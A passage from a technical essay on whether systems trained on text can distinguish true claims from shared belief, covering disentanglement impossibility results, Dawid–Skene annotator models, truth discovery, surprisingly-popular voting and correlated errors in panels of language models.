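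Changes of opinion also add information, but mostly about belief. Suppose that a community's belief switches on and off at fixed rates, and that the community makes one yes-or-no statement each year. A theorem in Allman and colleagues' paper implies that the joint frequencies of three consecutive statements generically determine the switching rates and how faithfully the statements express the belief, again up to swapping the labels. The truth of a fixed claim does not switch, so the hidden state in this model is the belief B. To learn about the truth T, we must assume that people usually change their minds in the direction of the truth. That is plausible in fields where evidence accumulates, but opinion on whether eggs are bad for the heart has reversed more than once, so at least one reversal must have moved away from the truth.

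The most promising exception is a fact that affects text even though nobody means to report it. If celery caused migraine, people's diaries would mention more headaches after celery soup, even if no diarist suspected celery. Suppose this pattern appears for 80% of the foods that cause migraine and 10% of those that don't, whatever the community believes. The world where belief tracks truth and the world where it does not would then no longer produce the same text, because the pattern would appear for about 77% of the foods the community blames in the first world and 45% in the second.

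We used the figures of 80% and 10% to interpret the diaries, but a model would have to learn them. By the earlier count, three sources are enough. These can be shared belief, the diaries, and some unrelated trace, such as painkiller sales when a food is in season. If their errors are independent, all the rates are generically identifiable, including P(T | B). If belief were exactly unrelated to truth, it would not count as a source, and we would need another trace to recover all the rates.

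The diaries may again not be independent of belief, because people who blame celery may notice and write down more of the headaches that follow it. Some claims, such as one about why a medieval king changed his mind, also leave few traces of this kind. Measurements are traces that people make deliberately, and they could determine P(T | B) for the kinds of claims they cover.

### A separate limit on recovering what speakers meant

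Recent work has established another limit on learning from text, which is easy to confuse with this one. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, ask how well any system can recover what a speaker meant from the words alone. A builder who shouts "Slab!" means that someone should bring one, which is obvious on the building site but not from the word. They divide the uncertainty about a speaker's meaning M, given the utterance U, into two parts:

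H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U).

H measures uncertainty, and C is the context that speaker and listener share. The first term on the right is the ambiguity that remains even when the context is known, and the second is the ambiguity that only the context can resolve. Together they set an upper bound on how often any system given only U can recover the meaning, however much text it trained on. Cheng and Cotterell tested the theory on artificial languages, omitted pronouns in Mandarin and descriptions of colours.

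Contextualized data should ease this problem, because C includes the source, venue and date of each record. But these details would not supply P(T | B), the probability that a claim is true given what the community believes. Even if a network interpreted every sentence correctly and identified the community's beliefs exactly, it would still be right about only half the claims in the world where belief is unrelated to truth.

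### LawZero's requirement that the data be informative

Bengio and colleagues do not assume that any large body of text is enough. Requirement 3.16 of their proposal states that the data must be informative, in the sense that

I(D<sub>n</sub>; W) → I(O; W) as n → ∞.

W is the causal model of the world, and O is the set of variables that are observable in principle. I is *mutual information*, the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another, calculated here under the prior. The requirement means that accumulating records eventually provide as much information about the causal model as all the observable variables together would.

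How demanding the requirement is depends on what counts as observable. Bengio and colleagues count a statement as observable if it has some chance of entering the dataset as a direct observation, or if it follows with certainty from such statements. They exclude people's intentions, thoughts and beliefs, to which a system can at best assign probabilities. "Celery causes migraine" would be observable if trials could settle it and their results could enter the data. The requirement would then be demanding, because the data would eventually have to contain as much information about celery as the trials do.

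If only assertions are observable, the requirement is easy to meet and does not help. The two worlds in the table each have a prior probability of one half, so choosing between them takes one bit of information. All the assertions anyone could make supply zero bits, so I(O; W) = 0, and any dataset of assertions satisfies the requirement, even one with a single record. Meeting the requirement guarantees that the data include what observation could reveal, but observation may still be unable to reveal whether the claim is true.

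For claims that nobody can observe, Bengio and colleagues promise only that a system with enough computation could be certain of statements such as "the posterior for this claim is between 0.70 and 0.75", which follow from the prior and the data. In the example, that statement would be correct because the posterior is 0.72, although the probability would be 0.94 or 0.50 if we knew which world we were in.

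## The impossibility of unsupervised disentanglement and what it implies here

Researchers who train networks on images have faced a similar problem. A picture of a shape on a plain background depends on a few separate factors, such as the shape's size, position and colour. *Disentanglement* means recovering these factors from the pictures, so that each number in the network's internal description changes with only one factor. For text, it would mean representing the truth in one variable and the speaker's errors in another.

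### Remixing independent factors

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that disentanglement is impossible without further assumptions. Suppose the pictures depend on two latent variables, z₁ for size and z₂ for horizontal position, drawn independently from the same bell curve (a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1). Now define two new variables:

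w₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and w₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

This rotates the plane of possible values by 45 degrees. The cloud of points is round, so the rotation doesn't change it, and w₁ and w₂ are again independent with the same bell curves. A program could work out z₁ and z₂ from w₁ and w₂ and draw the same pictures. Yet changing w₁ alone makes the shape both larger and further to the right. Nobody who sees only the pictures can tell whether they came from the z's or the w's.

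The proof extends this to independent continuous variables with other distributions. We replace each variable by its percentile, and each percentile by the matching point on a bell curve. We then rotate the result and undo the two replacements. The new variables have the same joint distribution as the old ones, but each new variable depends on all the old ones. Infinitely many rotations are suitable, so infinitely many remixed models fit the pictures equally well.

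A method can still succeed if it has the right *inductive bias*, an assumption that favours some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. In a Bayesian system, the prior provides this bias.

### What happened in practice

Locatello and colleagues also tested whether six methods of the time had a suitable bias. All were versions of the variational autoencoder, which pairs a network that infers latent variables from a picture with one that reconstructs the picture from them. Each version added a term to the training objective that encouraged separate factors. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven data sets, using six strengths of each added term and 50 random seeds (the starting points for a run's random choices), then scored the models against the true factors.

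The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. No measure computed without the true factors, including how well a model reconstructed its images, reliably identified the good runs. Settings that had done well in one run matched or beat randomly chosen settings 80.7% of the time on the same data set and score. This fell to 59.3% on a randomly chosen data set, and to 54.9% when the score was also chosen at random.

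These were small image models, and a Predictor would have a different objective. Bengio and colleagues require that objective to have a single minimum, the exact posterior, so any two runs that reached it would agree. Runs that stopped short of it might disagree, and the image results suggest that comparing their losses could be a poor way to choose between them.

### Remixing truth and error

Claims are either true or false, so the theorem about continuous variables doesn't strictly cover them, but we can build a discrete version. Let T equal 1 when a claim is true and 0 when it is false, each with probability 0.5. Let E equal 1 when the speaker makes an error, which happens with probability 0.2 whether or not the claim is true. The speaker asserts true claims and stays silent on false ones, except that an error reverses this. Let A equal 1 when the speaker asserts the claim. Then A = T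 xor E, which is 1 when exactly one of T and E is 1.

| T | E | Share of claims | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The speaker asserts half of the claims that involve no error (0.4 out of 0.8) and half of those that do (0.1 out of 0.2). A is therefore a fair coin independent of E, just as T is. We can replace the pair (T, E) with (A, E) without changing the distribution of the latent variables or of the assertions. In the new model, "truth" is whatever the speaker asserts, and E is a coin that affects nothing. This model copies the speaker's assertions, so it gives the wrong answer for 20% of claims.

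As with the two worlds compared earlier, the exact posterior can only average the two models. With equal priors, it gives an asserted claim a probability of 0.9, halfway between 0.8 and 1, no matter how many assertions the data contain.

The exchange works because T is a fair coin. Yeredor (2010), in *Independent Component Analysis Over Galois Fields*, proved that A and E cannot be independent otherwise. If 30% of claims were true, the speaker would assert 30% of claims when making no error and 70% when making one, so A and E would not be independent. Yeredor also showed that one can recover sources mixed in this way if and only if none of them is a fair coin.

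That result doesn't let us recover truth here, because it requires as many observed mixtures as sources. We have one mixture, A, for the two sources T and E. An infallible speaker could also assert the same share of claims, as in the earlier example with a single source.

### Whether the theorem's premises hold for claims

The image theorem concerns a learner that is given separate pictures and no information about the variables behind them. Training on contextualized data gives a system some of that missing information.

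The world model observes the assertions and stores them under their own names. Bengio and colleagues argue that requiring a separate variable for the truth of each asserted claim helps to prevent collapse. But two variables with different names can still always take the same value, as T and A do in the remixed model. Requiring their values to differ would be wrong whenever the speaker is reliable. The assertions correspond to the pictures in the theorem, so the theorem still applies even though the model observes them.

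The latent variables also have names in ordinary language, whereas the z's and w's are only coordinates. A name can help if the network uses the variable as its name implies. A "speaker error" is by definition a mismatch between T and A, so setting T equal to A would make every E zero. Anyone who knew that the speaker errs 20% of the time could reject that model, but they would have to learn the error rate from something other than the assertions. They would also have to assume that the network uses each variable as its name implies. LawZero defends this assumption by arguing that language fixes what a latent variable means.

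Differences between sources can provide a way around the impossibility result. As calculated earlier, we can work out the error rates of three speakers from how often they agree, if they err independently and do better than chance. The data would then rule out a model that copies one fallible speaker, because such a model implies that the speaker's error rate is zero.

This escape fails if the speakers share a belief B. Let E now be the community's mistake, so that B = T xor E, and let each speaker report B with independent slips. If T is a fair coin, we can exchange T for B just as we exchanged it for A. However many speakers there are, the text is the same after the exchange, because the facts reach it only through the shared belief.

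Finally, the truth of one claim can constrain the truth of another. "Celery causes migraine" and "celery never causes migraine" cannot both be true, though different writers may assert both. The truth variables are therefore dependent, and the theorem was proved only for independent ones, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent variables. The constraint rules out a variable that marks every asserted claim as true, but a consistent set of false beliefs still satisfies it. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves a related result about contrast-consistent search, a method that looks inside a language model for a feature with opposite values on a statement and its negation. Arbitrary features can meet that condition, so using consistency to find truth requires the further assumption that truth is the consistent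 feature the method will find.

### What restores identifiability

One way to recover the factors is to restrict the model. *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the latent variables come from a mixture of bell curves and that the function producing the data is made of linear pieces, as in many neural networks. Its weakest result recovers the distribution of the latent variables up to a linear transformation and a shift, which still allows the 45-degree turn. Stronger assumptions rule out that turn. The assumption that speakers err independently plays a similar role for claims. Other researchers have added information instead of restricting the model.

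#### Auxiliary variables

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, added an observed variable u, such as a time or a class label, that changes the distribution of the latent variables. If size varies a lot in one batch of pictures and position varies a lot in another, plotting size against position gives an ellipse for each batch. A rotation that would leave a circular cloud of points unchanged would tilt these ellipses. The method requires the latent variables to be independent once u is fixed, and u must take enough different values. Five latent variables with one changing parameter each require at least six values of u. In simulations with 40 values of u, the method recovered five latent variables with an average correlation above 0.95, while three versions without u failed.

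For text, the counterpart of u is the source, venue and date on each contextualized record. The theorem also requires that different settings of the latent variables produce different data, apart from random noise. Truth and error violate this requirement, because a true claim reported correctly and a false claim reported wrongly both give A = 1. Suppose half the claims are true in one field and 30% in another, and the speaker errs on 20% in both. The speaker then asserts 50% of the claims in the first field and 38% in the second. An infallible speaker would assert the same percentages if 50% and 38% of the claims were true, so labelling the fields does not distinguish the two cases.

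Khemakhem and colleagues' proof also does not cover discrete data, such as yes-or-no assertions. They first said that it did, then withdrew the claim after finding an error. Their experiments still suggest that the result may hold for such data.

#### Paired observations

In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020), Locatello, Poole and colleagues used pairs of pictures that share some factors, like two video frames of a robot arm in which only one joint has moved. After a remix, moving that joint would change every variable, so the remixed model would no longer fit the pairs. Their theorem assumes that the factors are continuous and that the number of changed factors is known, but not which ones changed. In experiments with more than 15,000 models, they estimated this number from the data, and the pairs were enough to learn the factors reliably.

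Two sources that discuss the same claim form a natural pair, because they share T while their personal errors may differ. This is closer to "match pairing" in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (2019), where the learner knows which factor a pair shares. But two members of one community also share B. *Thought Communication in Multiagent Collaboration* (2025) separates what pairs of AI agents share from what is private to each. Applied to writers, this kind of separation would leave truth and common belief together in the shared part.

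A better pair would hold truth fixed while belief changes. Medical textbooks from 1980 and 2000 disagree about what causes most stomach ulcers, although the cause didn't change between those years. Requiring the same T for both books rules out a variable that matches the prevailing opinion when each book was written. But the requirement doesn't show which book was right, so a variable that matches the latest opinion for both books would pass.

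#### A few labels

The most direct remedy is to supply some labels for the true factors. In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) trained more than 52,000 models on four image data sets. Labels for 100 pictures, between 0.01% and 0.5% of each data set, were enough to select good models, and using the labels in training worked even better. The methods also worked well when each label had a 10% chance of being random.

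The counterpart of a labelled picture is an *anchor*, a claim whose truth value we know without relying on testimony. If the speaker errs on 20% of claims, 20 randomly chosen anchors have a 99% chance of including at least one error, which is enough to expose exact copying. Exposing belief-tracking takes more anchors. If well-informed opinion is wrong on 2% of claims, even 100 random anchors have a 13% chance of including none of its mistakes.

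Real anchors are also not a random sample, since some subjects are much easier to measure than others. The tolerance for noisy labels may not carry over either, because the errors in the image labels were random. "Verified facts" chosen because nearly everyone accepts them would be wrong exactly where shared belief is wrong.

### Concepts inside language models

Recent work applies the same theory to language models, with concepts such as topic or sentiment as the latent variables. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, studied models trained to predict the next word. Under certain conditions, the model's internal description f(x) of a text x is approximately

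f(x) ≈ M ℓ(x) + b,

where ℓ(x) lists the logarithms of the posterior probabilities of the possible combinations of concepts given the text, M is a fixed matrix and b is a constant. They found results consistent with this in three families of language models, Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek. The matrix mixes the probabilities together, so further work is needed to separate them. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, derived a similar formula for individual concepts and noted that many different separations fit the same internal description. They chose among them by assuming that only a few concepts are active in any one text.

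Both results require the text to leave almost no doubt about the concepts. That is a reasonable assumption for topic, and often for what a writer believes, but not for truth. In the earlier example, after one health writer says that celery causes migraine, the posterior probability that it does is 0.25, which leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty out of a possible 1. The formula could therefore hold for belief without giving us any information about truth.

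*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) came closer to separating individual concepts by using pairs of texts. The method explains the difference between a model's internal descriptions of the two texts with as few concept changes as possible. It recovers the concepts up to order and scale, without labels, even if several change in each pair. But it cannot separate two concepts that always change together.

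To separate truth from popular belief, the data would need some pairs of claims that differ in how widely they are believed but not in truth, and others that differ in truth but not in belief. "The naked eye can see the Great Wall from the Moon" and "The naked eye can see a single brick from the Moon" are a pair of the first kind, since both are false but many people believe only the claim about the wall. The Great Wall claim and the melting point of gallium are a pair of the second kind. Such pairs are easy to find for popular misconceptions, but separating truth from well-informed belief requires pairs that include claims experts get wrong. Joshi and colleagues also assume that the model's internal description already encodes each concept. If a network had learned only what experts believe, the method could not recover a separate truth variable.

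## Inferring correct labels from unreliable annotators

Doctors who take the same patient's history sometimes write down different answers. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each doctor's error rates from such records without knowing the true answers. Researchers now use the method to combine labels from *annotators*, people who sort pictures or sentences into categories. The method is the closest working precedent for inferring a truth variable from assertions.

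In the model for yes-or-no claims, as before, a share π of the claims is true, and source j asserts a true claim with probability a<sub>j</sub> and a false one with probability b<sub>j</sub>. The sources err independently. With more than two categories, each annotator has a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often they give each answer for each true category.

If we knew which claims were true, we could count each source's errors. If we knew the error rates, we could use Bayes' rule to infer which claims are probably true. We know neither, so Dawid and Skene used *expectation–maximization* (EM), which starts from a guess and alternates between the two calculations.

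The *expectation step* holds the error rates fixed and computes q<sub>i</sub>, the probability that claim i is true. We multiply the prior odds, π/(1 − π), by a<sub>j</sub>/b<sub>j</sub> for each source that asserts the claim and by (1 − a<sub>j</sub>)/(1 − b<sub>j</sub>) for each source that denies it.

The *maximization step* holds the q's fixed and re-estimates the rates. The new π is the average of the q's, and the others are

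a<sub>j</sub> = (sum of q<sub>i</sub> over the claims that source j asserts) / (sum of q<sub>i</sub> over all claims),

b<sub>j</sub> = (sum of 1 − q<sub>i</sub> over the claims that source j asserts) / (sum of 1 − q<sub>i</sub> over all claims).

### One round by hand

Suppose three sources answer yes or no to five claims. We start by setting each q to the share of sources that said yes.

| Claim | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Starting q | q after one round |
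|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| 3 | no | no | no | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| 4 | no | no | yes | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 5 | yes | no | yes | 0.67 | 0.73 |

The starting q's add up to 2.67, so π = 2.67/5 = 0.53. Source 1 asserts claims 1, 2 and 5, whose q's add up to 2.33, so a₁ = 2.33/2.67 = 0.88. The probabilities that these claims are false add up to 0.67, compared with 2.33 for all five claims, so b₁ = 0.67/2.33 = 0.29. The same calculation gives a₂ = 0.63 and b₂ = 0.14 for source 2, and a₃ = 0.75 and b₃ = 0.43 for source 3.

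The updated odds for claim 2 are 1.14 × 3.06 × 4.38 × 0.44 = 6.7, a probability of 0.87. For claim 5 they are 1.14 × 3.06 × 0.44 × 1.75 = 2.7, or 0.73. Both claims had two votes out of three, but a yes from source 2 now counts for more than a yes from source 3, which also asserted claim 4 against the other two.

In the next maximization step, source 1's rates improve to 0.94 and 0.19. It looks more reliable because it agrees with the current estimates, which then move closer to its answers. This feedback can identify the good sources when there are thousands of claims, but with five claims and seven unknowns it can just as easily favor a source that was merely lucky.

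Once annotators' error rates are known, a minority can outweigh a majority. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example in which an item has a prior probability of 0.2 of being true and two of three annotators say yes. Those two say yes to 75% and 65% of true items, but also to 40% and 30% of false ones. The third annotator, who says no, does so for only 10% of true items and 80% of false ones. Given all three answers, the probability that the item is true falls to 0.11.

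### Results against majority vote

*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) compares the methods on three data sets labelled by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

| Task | Items | Annotators | Majority vote: errors | Dawid–Skene: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text retrieval | 19,033 | 762 | 34.9% | 30.0% |
| Bird pictures | 108 | 39 | 21.3% | 12.0% |
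| Whether one text implies another | 800 | 164 | 10.3% | 7.3% |

Dawid–Skene performed best each time and ran in a few seconds or less. But estimating reliability doesn't always help. On the third task, two methods with simpler models of the annotators got 40% and 49% of the labels wrong, far worse than counting votes.

EM also finds only a local optimum, a solution that small changes can't improve, so the starting point matters. Starting from the votes assumes that most sources are usually right, which steers EM away from the solution in which true and false are swapped. Passonneau and Carpenter note that the model can't separate truth from lies if too many annotators deliberately give wrong answers.

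### Training a network on the labels

Dawid and Skene's model ignores the content of each item. In 2010, Raykar and colleagues added a classifier that takes the item's content as input, and trained it while jointly estimating the annotators' error rates. The classifier's output replaces π, so each item has its own prior. Once trained, the classifier can label items that nobody has annotated, which brings the method closer to the Predictor, which would have to judge claims it had never seen.

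Rodrigues and Pereira (2017), in *Deep Learning from Crowds*, did this with neural networks. They first used EM, but it was hard to decide how long to train the network between updates of the error rates. Their alternative, the *crowd layer*, adds a separate matrix for each annotator that converts the network's class probabilities into a prediction of that annotator's label. Training adjusts the network and the matrices together to predict the labels, which avoids alternating between the two. The user then removes the matrices and keeps the network's own output as the estimate of the truth.

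But this objective doesn't force the network to output the true label. Suppose an annotator labels 80% of cat pictures "cat" and 80% of dog pictures "dog". For a clear picture of a cat, the network could output a probability of 1 for "cat", with a matrix that lowers it to 0.8, or output 0.8 itself, with a matrix that changes nothing. Both predict the labels equally well, but in the second case the network has learned the annotator's errors as if they were uncertainty about the animal. Tanno, Saeedi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Learning From Noisy Labels By Regularized Estimation Of Annotator Confusion* that infinitely many combinations of network and matrix fit perfectly. This is the same kind of ambiguity as in the rotated image factors.

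Rodrigues and Pereira dealt with it informally. They kept the matrices simple and started each one as the identity matrix, which represents an annotator who never makes mistakes. Tanno and colleagues instead added a penalty on the *trace* of each matrix, the sum of the annotator's probabilities of being right for each class. In the cat example, the identity matrix has a trace of 1 + 1 = 2 and the correct matrix has a trace of 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, so the penalty favours the correct one. Any lower trace would worsen the fit, because the network would have to output a probability above 1 to preserve it.

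Tanno and colleagues proved that minimizing the trace recovers every annotator's true matrix if the model fits the labels exactly and the annotators are good enough on average. With two classes, "good enough" means that the average a exceeds the average b. Minimizing the trace counters copying because a model whose truth variable copies fallible sources must overestimate their reliability.

The proof requires that an annotator's errors depend only on a picture's true class. Shared misconceptions violate this requirement. People who believe the Great Wall is visible from the Moon correctly reject most other false claims, so their error depends on the particular claim and not only on its being false. A network that reads the claim can learn to predict the misconception, which would make it fit the text better.

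Results on real labels suggest that it helps to allow for occasional items on which annotators depart from their usual error rates. On ImageNet-15N, a set of pictures labeled by human annotators, Ibrahim and colleagues report 94% accuracy for a method that does this, compared with 61% for the crowd layer and 68% for the trace penalty. The gaps on two other data sets were only about five percentage points. The method also relies on the exceptions being rare, which they may not be in a field where most writers share a mistaken theory.

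The penalty can also remove justified uncertainty. For example, annotators might see sharp photographs and never err, while the network sees blurred copies that justify only probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8. Training could stretch the network's outputs to range from 0 to 1 and account for the blur by estimating that annotators are right only 80% of the time. This fits each annotator's labels just as well and has a lower trace. A Predictor trained this way could return 0 or 1 where the evidence supports only 0.2 or 0.8.

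### Copies counted as independent sources

The most serious failure of the Dawid–Skene model comes from its assumption of independence. Suppose a claim has an even prior. Two independent sources, each right 80% of the time, deny it. Ten websites assert it, but all ten copied one source that is right 60% of the time. If we treat the ten as independent, the odds that the claim is true are

(0.6/0.4)<sup>10</sup> × (0.2/0.8)<sup>2</sup> = 57.7/16 = 3.6,

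a probability of 0.78. If we count the copies once, the odds are 1.5/16 = 0.094, a probability of 0.09.

Here we supplied the correct accuracies. If EM has to estimate them from many such claims, the result is worse. The ten copies always agree with one another and outvote the other two sources, so EM estimates that they are almost never wrong. The good sources agree with them on only 56% of claims (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4), so EM rates those sources as little better than chance. It then accepts the copied source's answer with near certainty, although that answer is wrong 40% of the time.

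Database researchers met this problem when they combined conflicting information from websites, a task they call *truth discovery*. In *Integrating Conflicting Data*, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009) detected copying mainly from shared mistakes. Careful sources will often reach the same right answer independently, so a shared mistake is stronger evidence of copying. Mapmakers have used this idea to catch copyists by adding a street that doesn't exist.

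Shared mistakes are stronger evidence of copying than shared correct answers. Suppose each source is right 80% of the time and each question has ten equally likely wrong answers. Two independent sources give the same wrong answer with probability 0.2 × 0.2/10 = 0.004. If the second source copies 80% of its answers from the first, this probability rises to about 0.16, or 40 times higher. The probability that both give the right answer rises only from 0.64 to 0.77. Yes-or-no claims have only one wrong answer, so copying makes a shared mistake only about four times as likely.

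Counting shared mistakes requires knowing which answers are wrong. Dong and colleagues therefore alternated between estimating the true answers, each source's accuracy and the copying between sources, much as EM does. This can work when enough good sources are outside the copying group. If nearly every source repeats the same error, the method will label the error as true, and the agreement will no longer suggest copying.

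Other methods model the dependence without identifying who copied whom. In the three-layer model of Jaffe and colleagues, described earlier, each source follows one of several hidden teachers. Ibrahim and colleagues explain how an algorithm can fit such a model. It groups annotators whose answers are strongly correlated, runs a method such as Dawid–Skene within each group to recover the group's common answer, and then combines the groups as if each were one source. In a simulation with 80 annotators in four groups, this gave more accurate labels than ignoring the groups. In the example with ten websites, it would leave three independent sources, just enough to estimate their error rates.

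Sources can make the same mistake without any contact. In a project Passonneau and Carpenter describe, annotators marking names in text tended to miss the same hard-to-recognize ones. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, extend the Dawid–Skene model to allow for this, with separate terms for how difficult each item is, how well it distinguishes good annotators from bad ones, and how easy it is to guess. They call what the model infers "consensus categories", which is more careful than "truth" because the consensus is wrong if a claim misleads nearly everyone in the same direction. A difficulty term can't reveal that error from the answers alone.

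### Asking people to predict one another

The *surprisingly popular* rule of Prelec and colleagues, described earlier, can find the right answer even when the majority is wrong, because it compares people's votes with their predictions of the vote.

In the earlier example, 90% of people say yes if the answer is yes and 60% say yes if it is no. Suppose both answers are equally likely beforehand. Someone who leans towards yes gives yes a probability of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6, and so predicts that 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78% will say yes. Someone who leans towards no gives yes a probability of 0.2 and predicts 66%. If the answer is no, the average prediction is 73% but only 60% say yes, so "no" is surprisingly popular. If the answer is yes, the average prediction is 77% and 90% say yes.

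The predictions differ because people treat their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) restates the guarantee that, as the crowd grows, the rule gives the right answer with probability 1, even if individual votes are less accurate than random guesses.

The rule depends on people knowing roughly how popular each answer would be, whichever answer is correct. If the correct answer is no and 60% of people say yes, but people predict that only 55% will, the rule wrongly picks yes. People must also answer honestly. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) notes that the original rule is for people who don't answer strategically, and presents a different mechanism for voters who care about the outcome. Having many possible answers is another obstacle. Prelec and colleagues' 2017 results covered questions with two possible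 states of the world and some special cases, and according to *Identifying Wisdom (of the Crowd)* (2021), Prelec and McCoy extended them to any number of states in 2022. A full prediction over rankings of just six items would need 720 probabilities from each person.

### Panels of language models

Since 2025, several groups have applied these methods to the answers of language models, which have learned from much of the same text. The models' mistakes are highly correlated. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that got a test question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but a majority vote can't identify the right answer when only one model gives it.

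More models don't solve the problem. Suppose N models are each right with probability p, and the average correlation between two models' results is ρ. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share that are right:

p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

If ρ = 0, the variance shrinks towards zero as N grows. Otherwise it levels off at p(1 − p)ρ. We get the same variance from N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent models, so this is the effective number of votes.

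Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how many independent votes nine models from seven developers were worth. All nine were released before 2026. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.18 independent votes, and adding more similar models could not raise that above 2.6. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, while models with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

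Dawid–Skene did slightly worse than the vote here, at 70.7%, probably because it counted correlated errors as evidence of reliability. Choosing models from different developers didn't help much either, since each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation.

The "correct" answer in this task was the majority opinion of 100 people, so in some of the shared errors the models may have been right and most people wrong. Disputed answers can't be the whole explanation, though, because Kohli found only 1.99 effective votes on a different test, which had fixed answers.

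*Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) uses information about how models' answers relate to one another, and its weighted rules gave the best results in most of its comparisons with majority vote and Dawid–Skene. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied Dawid–Skene to only two language models, too few to identify their error rates from agreement alone, and started the calculation from 400 human labels.

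### Writers choose what to say

The comparison between annotators and writers fails because an annotator answers a question that somebody else chose. *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) describes the Dawid–Skene process in three steps: a true label is drawn, each annotator forms an answer, and we see that answer with some fixed probability. That probability doesn't depend on the answer, so a missing answer carries no information.

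Whether people publish depends partly on what they have to report. Suppose a trial has a 0.8 probability of finding that celery causes migraine if it does, and 0.05 if it doesn't. Twenty teams run independent trials, only those that find an effect publish, and one article appears. If we consider only that article, it multiplies the odds that celery causes migraine by 16. If we also know that the other 19 teams ran trials and published nothing, the evidence strongly favours the opposite conclusion, because exactly one positive result out of 20 has a probability of 0.38 if celery doesn't cause migraine and less than one in a trillion if it does.

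We can't count silence as a denial either. Hardly anyone writes that Napoleon had kneecaps, though everyone would say yes if asked. Suppose writers state 1% of such obvious truths (a = 0.01) and 5% of the popular errors on similar subjects (b = 0.05). They may know the subjects well, but they assert a larger share of the false claims than of the true ones. An algorithm that assumes a is greater than b would then label the errors as true and the obvious facts as false.

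Annotators also choose from a fixed list of answers. *Best-of-∞* (2025) points out that confusion matrices don't directly apply to language models' free text, which has no such list. Human writing has none either, so a system must first decide which sentences make the same claim.

Finally, what people say depends on whom they are talking to. Parents tell their children that Santa Claus brought the presents, but tell other adults which shop the presents came from. One pair of error rates can't describe what a parent says to both audiences. We could estimate a separate pair for each audience, but most writers have published too little for that, and few of their claims have been discussed by many other people.

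## Posterior collapse: when a latent variable goes unused

In the Dawid–Skene model, the truth variable is the only link between sources, so the model can't explain their agreement without it. A neural network can also predict one article directly from another. If it does this well enough, the truth variable no longer improves the predictions, and its posterior stays at the prior. This disuse is called *posterior collapse*, and researchers have studied it mostly in variational autoencoders.

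### The variational objective

A *variational autoencoder* (VAE) trains two networks together. The *encoder* is an amortized inference network that takes a text A and returns q(T | A), an approximate posterior for the latent variable T. The *decoder* takes a value of T and assigns the text a probability, p(A | T). The decoder and the prior p(T) form a complete model, whose exact posterior is p(T | A). Most VAEs have many continuous latent variables, but one yes-or-no variable is enough to show the problem.

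Ideally, training would maximize log p(A), the log probability of the text after averaging over T. With many latent variables that average is infeasible to compute, so training maximizes a quantity that can't exceed it:

E<sub>q</sub>[log p(A | T)] − KL(q(T | A) ‖ p(T)).

The first term measures how well the decoder predicts the text when we draw T from the encoder's answer. KL, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only if they are the same. The second term is therefore a charge for moving away from the prior. He, Spokoyny and colleagues (2019), in *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders*, analyse an equivalent form:

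log p(A) − KL(q(T | A) ‖ p(T | A)).

Here the score is the log probability of the text minus a penalty for the encoder's error. Neither term rewards a model for having an informative T.

### Two sources and a fair coin

Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 0.5, and a magazine and a website are each right 80% of the time, independently. The probability that both assert the claim is 0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.34. If both do, the exact posterior probability that the claim is true is 0.32/0.34 = 16/17, or about 0.94.

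An encoder that returns 0.94 pays no penalty, so the score is ln 0.34 = −1.079. Now suppose that it returns 0.8, as if it had read only one of the sources. The penalty is

0.8 ln(0.8 ÷ 16/17) + 0.2 ln(0.2 ÷ 1/17) = 0.115 nats.

A *nat* is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.

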